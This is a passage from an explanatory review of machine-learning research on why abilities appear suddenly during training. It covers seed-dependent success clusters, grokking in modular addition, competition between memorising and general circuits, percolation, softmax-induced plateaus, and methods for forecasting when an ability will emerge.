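The researchers also drew curves in the usual way, with one run per model size and the same seed throughout. Some seeds gave a sudden jump and others a steady rise. The seed doesn't explain the difference, because the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes. Each curve is a series of separate draws, and it jumps when one draw comes from the failing cluster and the next from the successful one.

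To check whether exact-match scoring had caused the split, Zhao and colleagues averaged the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token over all answers. The runs still formed clusters. This measure has no cut-off, so a cut-off can't have caused them. But it depends on the worst-predicted token, so it doesn't show whether the successful runs were better at every token or only at a few critical ones.

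Success also depended on a minimum capacity. On addition, successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. These runs appeared abruptly, as a separate cluster of high scores. But success became the most common result only in larger networks, so someone with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum. On counting, single-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths in their training data, but none managed 60 numbers, whatever their width.

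When the researchers widened the counting networks without changing their depth, average accuracy fell over a range of widths and then recovered. Over that range, the successful runs kept getting better as width increased, but fewer runs succeeded. A wider network can represent anything a narrower one can, so a lack of capacity can't explain the drop.

### Answer format and knowledge as separate requirements

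Training hundreds of large models from scratch would be too expensive. Zhao and colleagues therefore took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, and replaced the last attention layer and the output weights with random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For the version with half a billion weights, they did this with 80 different sets of random values for each mixture.

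To score well, a model must know the answer and give it in the right format. Guessing among the four options scores 25 per cent, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers.

| Share of MMLU in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Mostly near zero |
| 10% | One cluster near zero, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or higher |

The jump from zero to 25 per cent therefore comes from learning the format, and only the score above 25 per cent reflects knowledge. Until a model learns the format, it gets no credit for what it knows. This is joint scoring where models meet one requirement late, as with colour in the experiments with small blue triangles.

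The loss on the right answers, a continuous measure, again showed more than accuracy did. At 10 per cent MMLU, this loss also split into clusters. At 5 per cent, it separated groups of models whose accuracies were all close to zero. The loss on the training mixture had a single peak across runs, so the clusters did not arise because some runs had trained badly in general.

With 10 per cent MMLU, the version with 1.5 billion weights always reached about 25 per cent or more. The larger model made five passes through the training data and the smaller one only two, so the apparent effect of size may come from the extra training. The experiment also left most of each network in place, presumably including most of its knowledge. It therefore shows how models recover the ability to express stored knowledge, which may differ from how they first acquire that ability.

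### What the failed runs were missing

Zhao and colleagues did not trace a circuit in any of these networks, so nobody knows whether a failed run lacked one part, several or none. Runs would fall into two clusters if the circuit's parts depended on each other and training ended at a fixed point, but they would also do so if the ability depended on a single attention pattern that is hard for training to find.

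Longer training might not have helped the failed runs on these tasks, so the deadline may not explain their failure. The researchers trained the networks for counting and addition until they had converged on the training lengths. A network that handles those lengths perfectly has almost no error left from which to learn a more general rule.

In another experiment, some failed runs had probably learned the wrong rule completely. The networks had to turn sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. Their training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a simpler one, which moves the first auxiliary. With three layers, most runs scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent but some scored zero, which means those runs applied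 the wrong rule every time.

Clamping could show whether failed runs lack a particular part or settle on a different solution. In the first case, supplying the part from the start of training should move nearly all seeds into the successful cluster. In the second, clamping should help only if it makes training less likely to reach that other solution.

### Many jumps in a smooth loss curve

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it acquires many abilities suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains how. It treats what a model learns as a long list of skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. The *k*th most common skill is useful in a share of the text proportional to *k*^−(α + 1), and the model learns the skills in order of frequency. Once it has learned *n* of them, the remaining error is the combined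 frequency of all the others, which is roughly proportional to *n*^−α. This curve is smooth because each new skill affects only a small share of the text.

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the number of skills a model has is proportional to its size, and its loss falls as a power of size. For six Pythia models, the measured exponent was 0.083. A model with ten times as many skills would then have a loss only about 17 per cent lower. If the smaller model had a few hundred skills, that small drop would come from thousands of new skills, each fully learned.

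Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 parity tasks whose frequencies followed such a law. A marker in each input told the network which task to solve. During training, the loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each task, while the average loss fell smoothly. The same happened when they varied the network's width or the amount of data instead of training time.

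Nam and colleagues worked out the mathematics for a simplified version. The strength of each skill is the product of two learned numbers, so it follows the S-shaped curve of the product model with two parts. The only difference is that the speed is proportional to the skill's frequency *f*. If *r* is the share of the skill present at the start and *c* is a constant, the share at time *t* is

1 / (1 + (1/*r* − 1) × e^(−2*cft*)).

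A skill that is half as common therefore takes twice as long to appear. When α is 0.6, the fifth skill is 13 times rarer than the first and takes 13 times as long.

To apply the formula to an ordinary two-layer network, the researchers fitted one constant on a network trained on a single skill. They then predicted when a network trained on five skills would learn each of them. Similar fits for data and network width gave thresholds of about 800 examples of a skill and about four hidden neurons to compute it. Frequent skills tend to take up neurons first, so a rare skill appears only in a wider network. The effect of width varied a lot between runs, because some networks learned a rare skill but not a common one. The researchers tested a transformer only for training time, and the order and spacing of its skills also followed the formula.

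Both models show how jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but they explain little about the parts of a circuit. Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill is indivisible, and Nam and colleagues build the finished skills into their equations, so training only increases the strength of those skills. In both models, learning one skill neither helps nor delays learning another. Michaud and colleagues accept that a network of dependencies between skills might be more realistic. Frequency alone would then not determine the order in which skills are learned, because a common skill that relies on a rare one would have to be learned after it.

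It is also unclear how much of language learning happens in separate jumps. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia model sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at a single size, but on most it fell over several. They suggest that most tokens benefit from several skills whose effects add up, but acknowledge that a smooth underlying process would explain the gradual improvement more simply. The sharp drops may not be real jumps either, because each size had only one training run and a drop may only reflect a lucky random seed.

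Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps hidden in the loss on single tokens. Training moves the weights in many directions at once. Their method, POLCA, selects directions along which the loss has high curvature and calculates how much of the change in each token's loss came from movement along each direction. It then groups tokens whose losses changed at the same time along the same direction.

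They tested POLCA on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers, where carrying a 1 is one part of getting a digit right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51 per cent of the tokens involved one, compared with 97 per cent in POLCA's best group. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because it makes a new set of groups for every direction and so has more chances of a high score. But one of the first two directions gave a group with 90 per cent carries, so the result is probably not due to chance.

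In a three-layer model trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups with a common grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Their losses changed suddenly along one direction while their actual loss curves stayed smooth. Such a change isn't necessarily a new ability, because movement in other directions can offset it. Along some directions, one group's loss fell while another's rose. The method needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models.

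### Forecasting from parts

If an ability depends on a part that forms earlier, detecting that part should help predict the ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models learned an artificial language with repeated passages and began to copy reliably between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was a previous-token score of 0.10 in the first layer, about twice the level in networks where no previous-token head formed.

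Copying appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm, and runs with an earlier alarm almost always learned to copy earlier. A threshold on the training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which runs learned to copy, but it gave only 50 steps of warning. With the rule fixed in advance, Howe predicted when copying would appear to within a 300-step window in 19 of 20 runs. These runs came from two settings that Howe had not used to set the rule.

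The alarm was less reliable when the previous-token head had another use. In a language where the previous token also helped with ordinary prediction, these heads formed in all ten runs in which Howe had prevented copying from developing. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required a small improvement in copying. OLMo-2, a public model trained on natural text, had a previous-token head after a billion tokens but could not yet copy.

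Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the interval of 975 steps. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the training time needed for the ability to appear, typically 84 per cent.

Measures that don't require knowing a circuit's parts are easier to apply but less informative. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a measure of how many dimensions a network's internal vectors occupy changed before the network learned each hard task, in six model sizes with three seeds each. But networks learn hard tasks late, so almost any early change will precede them, and a change in the whole network doesn't identify which ability will appear.

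These forecasts cover only the rest of a training run. To predict what a larger model will do, researchers would need to know how a model's size affects whether and when each part forms. They could train many small models of several sizes, measure how often and how early each part forms, and extrapolate. If one part limits the ability, how often that part forms should predict how often the ability appears. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such rates can change smoothly enough to extrapolate, but they measured whole abilities rather than parts, and in one range of sizes the rate fell as models grew. Michaud and colleagues propose estimating how often a skill would be useful in the training text, but this works only if skills are roughly independent.

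### Moving the threshold by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to forecast the threshold at which an ability appears without knowing the circuit's parts. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. The tasks included MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The ability still appeared at a threshold, but fine-tuning shifted that threshold to weaker models, and more fine-tuning examples shifted it further.

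They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss and found that models of different sizes with the same loss performed similarly, both before and after fine-tuning. This is evidence against the idea that these tasks require a minimum capacity, at least between 3 and 13 billion weights. Larger models seem to do better because they reach a lower loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites other work that also ties abilities more closely to a loss threshold than to the number of weights.

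The forecast assumes that the threshold *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples *D* as

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*,

where *k*, α and *C* are fitted constants. Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to the 3-billion-weight checkpoints, then extended it down to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain. On all four tasks, the prediction for models without fine-tuning was within 0.1 of the true threshold in loss. By leaving out their stronger checkpoints, they found how far ahead the method worked. It could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation for MMLU and GSM8K, and about half for the other two tasks. Once an ability has begun to improve, by contrast, OpenAI has predicted further progress from models with a thousandth of the computation.

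They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which every Llama 2 model scored below 0.2 per cent. They put the threshold at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody could check the forecast. The loss at the predicted threshold was only 0.15 lower than that model's, so an error of 0.1, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would mean a large error in model size.

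Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already has, or help it form a missing part faster. A few hundred examples were sometimes enough, which suggests most of the necessary parts were already there. But the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance even after fine-tuning, so they probably lacked something the examples could not quickly supply. Tracing a known circuit before and after fine-tuning, in checkpoints on both sides of the new threshold, would show which parts had changed.

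## Other causes of sudden improvement and how to tell them apart

An ability can also appear suddenly when a working circuit has already been present for some time, or when the obstacle is in the training data or method. Researchers have studied four such causes closely in small networks. The parts of a circuit may depend on each other in these cases too, so the question is often how much each cause contributes.

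### Grokking and clock arithmetic

The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples long before it succeeds on new ones. Nanda and colleagues studied it with addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

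Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This keeps changing the network even when the training loss is close to zero, and it favours solutions that reach the same loss with smaller weights.

The finished network adds by rotating around circles.

1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k*, the frequency, is a whole number. It stores the point as a cosine and a sine.
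2. Attention and a layer of neurons multiply these values to get the angle for the sum. They use the identity cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*), and a similar one for the sine.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

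Nanda and colleagues turned these two removals into progress measures. They kept only the five frequencies to measure how well the circuit works without the rest of the network's output. To measure how much the network still relies on memorised answers, they removed only those frequencies and calculated the loss on the training sums.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
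|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the second phase, the network gradually stopped relying on memorised answers, even for the training sums, although its ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. When everything except the five frequencies was removed from its output, it could solve new sums before its ordinary test accuracy rose. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes heavily with the general solution until the two are about equally strong.

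All three steps were already working when test accuracy jumped, which counts against the view that a last part switches the ability on. The main change was that weight decay removed the memorised answers. However, the circuit also got stronger during this clean-up, and the researchers picked the five frequencies from the finished network. A good control would be to apply the same filter with the final frequencies from another run, since these differ between seeds.

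### What remains of mutual dependence

Within each frequency, the effects of the circuit's steps multiply together, so the steps may depend on each other during learning. Nanda and colleagues did not clamp any step to test this. The effects of different frequencies are added together, and four other runs succeeded with three or four frequencies.

Loss also dropped sharply without a memorisation phase. When the training set contained at least 60 per cent of the sums, training and test loss fell steeply together. The researchers saw the same in three other tasks when they supplied fresh examples at every step, and grokking returned when they restricted the network to a few hundred examples. A shortage of data therefore explains why test accuracy lags behind training accuracy, but not why the general solution develops abruptly.

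For one of these tasks, the network had a single layer of attention heads, so no head could use another head's output. Each sequence contained one token numbered 10 or higher among smaller ones, and the network had to output that token. The loss still dropped sharply. If any parts depended on each other, they were probably the attention pattern and the weights that use what it retrieves.

The addition circuit did not form without weight decay, so we can't determine by changing the weight decay how much of the delay comes from building the circuit and how much from clearing away the memorised answers.

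### Competition between circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the general circuit's eventual success to its efficient use of weight. Memorising each additional example requires more weight, whereas a rule requires the same amount however many examples it covers. Weight decay therefore favours the rule only above a critical amount of training data. This implies that a network that has grokked should lose the ability if trained further on a much smaller set of examples, and the paper reports that experiments confirmed this. The idea that a circuit needs all its parts gives no reason to expect this loss.

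Near the critical amount, some networks settle at partial accuracy. Barez and colleagues count this as another prediction of the theory, but according to the original paper, the theory doesn't strictly imply it. The seed also affects how efficient both circuits are, so the critical amount differs from run to run.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the competing circuits among individual neurons. They trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on parity, the task in which a single relevant bit reveals nothing about the answer. Three of the 40 input bits were relevant. With only 1,000 training examples, the networks memorised first and generalised later. To find which neurons determined a network's predictions, the researchers removed those with the smallest incoming weights for as long as the predictions stayed the same. After the jump in accuracy,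 six neurons were enough to preserve the predictions in three runs, and eight in the other two.

This result doesn't establish that a finished circuit existed before the jump and was masked by a stronger one, though it is sometimes described that way. The weights of the few neurons that came to dominate the network were of ordinary size until shortly before the jump, then grew rapidly while most others shrank. Merrill and colleagues also measured how often these neurons alone agreed with the full network. But the full network was guessing before the jump, so disagreement with it doesn't show whether the few neurons could already solve the task. Measuring those neurons' accuracy at earlier checkpoints would have shown this.

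The small group also may not be a circuit that needs all its members. Merrill and colleagues suspect that it works like one of their hand-built solutions. In the version with eight neurons, each neuron recognises one of the eight possible three-bit patterns. If one neuron is missing, the network is at chance on an eighth of the inputs and still scores about 94 per cent. But each neuron needs all three bits to recognise its pattern.

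The memorising circuit may also get some examples right that were not in the training set. In a separate experiment with clock arithmetic, a network scored above chance on new sums before it grokked, because it could answer *b* + *a* if it had memorised *a* + *b*. It got almost nothing right on division, where the order matters.

### Competition and model size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the idea from training time to model size. They trained one-layer transformers of different widths on clock arithmetic. With 2,600 training sums, accuracy on new sums rose with width among the smallest models, fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, then began to rise again. The dip did not occur when they used 4,000 or more training sums.

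Some models did worse than smaller ones, which competition between circuits can explain but a minimum capacity for the circuit can't. The smallest models have no room to memorise every sum, so they can lower their training loss only by learning some of the rule. Medium-sized models can memorise every sum, and with so few examples, memorising is more efficient for them than learning the rule. The amount of data needed to favour the rule falls as models get wider, so larger models shift back towards it.

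Huang and colleagues then trained models on clock arithmetic together with subtraction problems that had random answers and so could only be memorised. Models had to be about 1,570 times larger to solve new sums. The necessary size fell when the two tasks had separate weights. Comparing shared with separate weights is close to a direct test of competition, since the tasks themselves stay the same.

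The researchers infer that small models fail because memorisation uses up their weights. But doubling the number of random answers from 3,000 to 6,000 hardly changed the model size needed, which a simple shortage of room doesn't easily explain. They also reported only the best of three runs at each size, so the threshold partly reflects how often models succeed. Song and Ye likewise argue in *Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* that room is only part of the explanation. They found that grokking depends on how fast a model memorises compared with how fast it generalises, and does not begin as soon as the model is large enough to memorise its training set.

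*Bridging Lottery ticket and Grokking* reports that the delay before generalisation disappears when training starts with a suitable subset of the network's connections. Full networks with weights of similar overall size still took much longer to generalise, so small weights alone don't explain the effect. But the experiment doesn't distinguish a circuit's need for all its parts from competition with memorisation, because choosing the right connections both supplies some of the circuit's structure and removes connections the network could have used to memorise.

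### Percolation

Percolation is the sudden formation of one large cluster as a random network gains links. Lubana and colleagues used percolation to explain how a model starts to combine things it has never seen together. They trained a transformer on an invented language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A sentence could give an entity only properties from its own class, so a man could be tall but a telephone could not. The model also practised unscrambling sentences and making sentences from given words. Every training step used new sentences, so the model had no fixed training set to memorise.

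Learning went through three stages.

- The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps.
- At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never to almost always choosing a verb that fitted the subject and object. Soon afterwards it became much better at the two practice tasks. The losses dropped as well, so the improvement did not come only from strict marking.
- Descriptions stayed close to the 10 per cent that a guess among ten classes would give until roughly 10,000 steps, then improved steadily to between 30 and 35 per cent. Remembering the pairs seen in training could explain at most about 20 per cent, so the model must have inferred other pairs.

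Suppose the model has seen that a man can walk, that a lawyer can walk and that a lawyer can be stoic. These three links connect "man" to "stoic", although the two have never appeared together. Let *E* be the number of entities in a class, *K* the number of properties and *p* the share of possible pairs that the model has learned. An entity then has *pK* links on average, and a property has *pE*. Moving from an entity to its properties, and from those to their other entities, multiplies the number of entities reached by about *p*²*EK*. Below 1 the chain dies out, and above 1 it spreads through much of the class. The threshold is therefore

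*p* = 1/√(*EK*), or about √(*EK*) learned pairs.

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties per class, this gives 402 pairs out of 162,000. The language allowed 24,300 pairs per class, about 60 times as many. The formula therefore can't predict when the transition happens unless we also know how many times the model has to see a pair before it learns the link. But it does predict that with four times as many properties, descriptions should take twice as many steps to start improving, and the curves matched this.

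The point in training when the model learned to unscramble descriptive sentences changed much more, by a factor of about eight when there were four times as many properties. If unscrambling had depended only on knowing the classes, both points would have shifted by the same factor. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation yet, but they suspect that the model also has to learn a circuit that uses this knowledge.

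Percolation resembles the need for several parts, since an ability improves little until there are many links. But the links are interchangeable, so any sufficiently dense set is enough, and removing a single link from a large cluster rarely matters. Percolation also predicts a bend in the curve followed by steady growth, which is how the model's descriptions improved.

### A stall caused by the softmax

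The softmax, the step that makes a head's attention weights add up to one, can also cause a plateau. In the main experiment of *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2024), each image combined two handwritten digits with two photographs of clothing. If the digits matched, the network had to name the garment at the top right; otherwise, it had to name the one at the bottom left. The training loss depended only on the final answer.

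The networks soon learned to recognise clothing, but they picked one of the two garments at random, and their accuracy stayed flat for many epochs. Training and test accuracy then jumped together, unlike in grokking. Only seven of ten runs made the jump within 1,000 epochs, and those seven took 207 epochs on average.

To see what the stalled networks lacked, the researchers trained simple classifiers on their internal vectors. The classifiers could recover each digit at every layer, but not which garment the digits indicated. The networks had the necessary information but had not combined it, because they attended too little to the digits.

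The softmax makes this hard to correct because positions that get little attention also get a weak training signal, as in Zucchet and colleagues' equations. In the stalled networks, the weights that determine attention received gradients 3 to 10 times smaller than the weights that determine what the heads copy.

Hoffmann and colleagues then used a modified softmax that magnifies small differences between scores. All ten runs succeeded, after 28 epochs on average. Simply enlarging the small gradients also worked in all ten runs, but took 119 epochs. On a harder version of the task, in which the digits and garments changed places, the modified softmax succeeded in three of the four runs, while the ordinary network and the one with enlarged gradients failed in all four. The modified softmax also made the sudden drop in loss come earlier in a language model trained on Wikipedia.

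Ordinary networks always succeeded when trained for 3,000 epochs, so they did not lack capacity. A convolutional network of similar size, which has no attention, learned the original task without a plateau, so needing two steps is not enough to cause a stall.

These results don't rule out that the parts depend on each other. Comparing the digits is useful only if later layers act on the comparison. In the product model, stronger gradients or better starting values would also shorten the plateau. The softmax seems to slow the learning of a part that the network needs anyway.

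### Comparing the explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause. Researchers have tested only some of these predictions. Grokking is a special case of competition, but it has its own row because it leaves a gap between training and test performance.

| Main cause | Continuous measures | Early signs of the parts | Supplying a part | Removing a rival circuit | Changing the seed |
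|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for several parts | The loss on relevant examples drops sharply | Faint parts that strengthen together, or all parts but one finished | The wait gets shorter or disappears | Little effect, unless the rival misdirects the parts | The wait varies with how crude the parts are at the start |
| Grokking | Test loss drops long after training loss | The circuit grows throughout the plateau | The gap between training and test shrinks | The ability shows before ordinary test accuracy rises | Memorisation ends at a similar time, but the later jump varies |
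| Competition between circuits | The loss drops when the balance shifts | Both circuits are present, with one dominant | Helps if it is enough to shift the balance | The ability appears earlier or in smaller models | Near the balance, a different circuit can win |
| Percolation | A bend followed by steady growth | Many learned links, but only in small groups | One link does little; many links bring the bend forward | No effect | Little variation, because many links average out |
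| Softmax fault | Training and test loss drop together | Information is present but not combined, with weak gradients for attention | The right attention pattern removes most of the wait | No effect | The wait and the success rate vary, but much less with a modified softmax |

Most of the explanations predict a sharp drop in loss, so continuous measures do little to tell them apart. The measure also has to fit the task. Lubana and colleagues point out that for 10 + 11, the answers 22 and 11 are each off by one in a single digit, but 22 is much closer to 21.

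Removing whatever competes with the circuit is a better test, as long as the removal doesn't also give the network part of the solution. Filtering a network's output with frequencies from its finished circuit might do this. Giving two tasks separate weights avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing the circuit in advance.

Variation between seeds is informative only if researchers identify what varies. In all five of Nanda and colleagues' runs, memorisation was complete by about epoch 1,400, but the circuits formed at different times. Averaging the runs would have hidden these differences in timing and made the jump look more gradual.

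It is unclear how far grokking applies to language models. Lubana and colleagues argue that grokking is unlikely to explain abilities that appear when a model sees almost every example only once, because that explanation relies on a memorised training set. Huang and colleagues in effect reply that pretraining mixes facts to memorise with rules to learn, so memorisation and rule learning can compete even without repeated examples. Their experiment supports this but used a fixed set of examples.

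### Why a finished model cannot settle the matter

Some of these causes leave little or no trace in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues found the same addition algorithm in networks that had grokked after thousands of epochs and in networks that had generalised immediately because they had more data. After the clean-up, the grokked networks' weights would contain little evidence that a memorised solution had caused a delay. Hoffmann and colleagues' networks also reached about 89.5 per cent accuracy with either softmax, although the delay before improvement was seven times as long with one of them.

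In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the general case for studying training. Interpretability researchers usually look for the computation that produced an answer, and the paper argues that a scientific explanation also has to cover why the model developed that computation. One of its examples is neurons that respond to a single class of image. Later research found that these neurons, which had seemed important to how networks recognise objects, harm performance and are left over from early training.

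Researchers could also wrongly conclude that an ability never needed a circuit because the finished model works without it. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models rely less on induction heads as they store more tasks in their weights. Switching off those heads after training might then do little harm, even if an ability could not have appeared without them.

We also can't tell from a single model which details of a circuit matter. Biderman and colleagues review research showing that the general mechanism tends to stay the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons that implement it change considerably. In other cases, the mechanism itself differs between seeds. A circuit diagram from one checkpoint might therefore describe something every successful run needs, or only how that run turned out.

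Saved checkpoints solve only part of the problem because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This works well for modular addition, where the same frequencies grow throughout training. But it would miss a part that was essential early in training and later disappeared, such as the Pythia heads that stopped behaving like induction heads.

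Biderman and colleagues prefer evidence from experiments that change the training itself, such as those by Chen and colleagues on attention to grammatical neighbours. Such experiments can detect a part that mattered only early in training, if researchers know which part to change.
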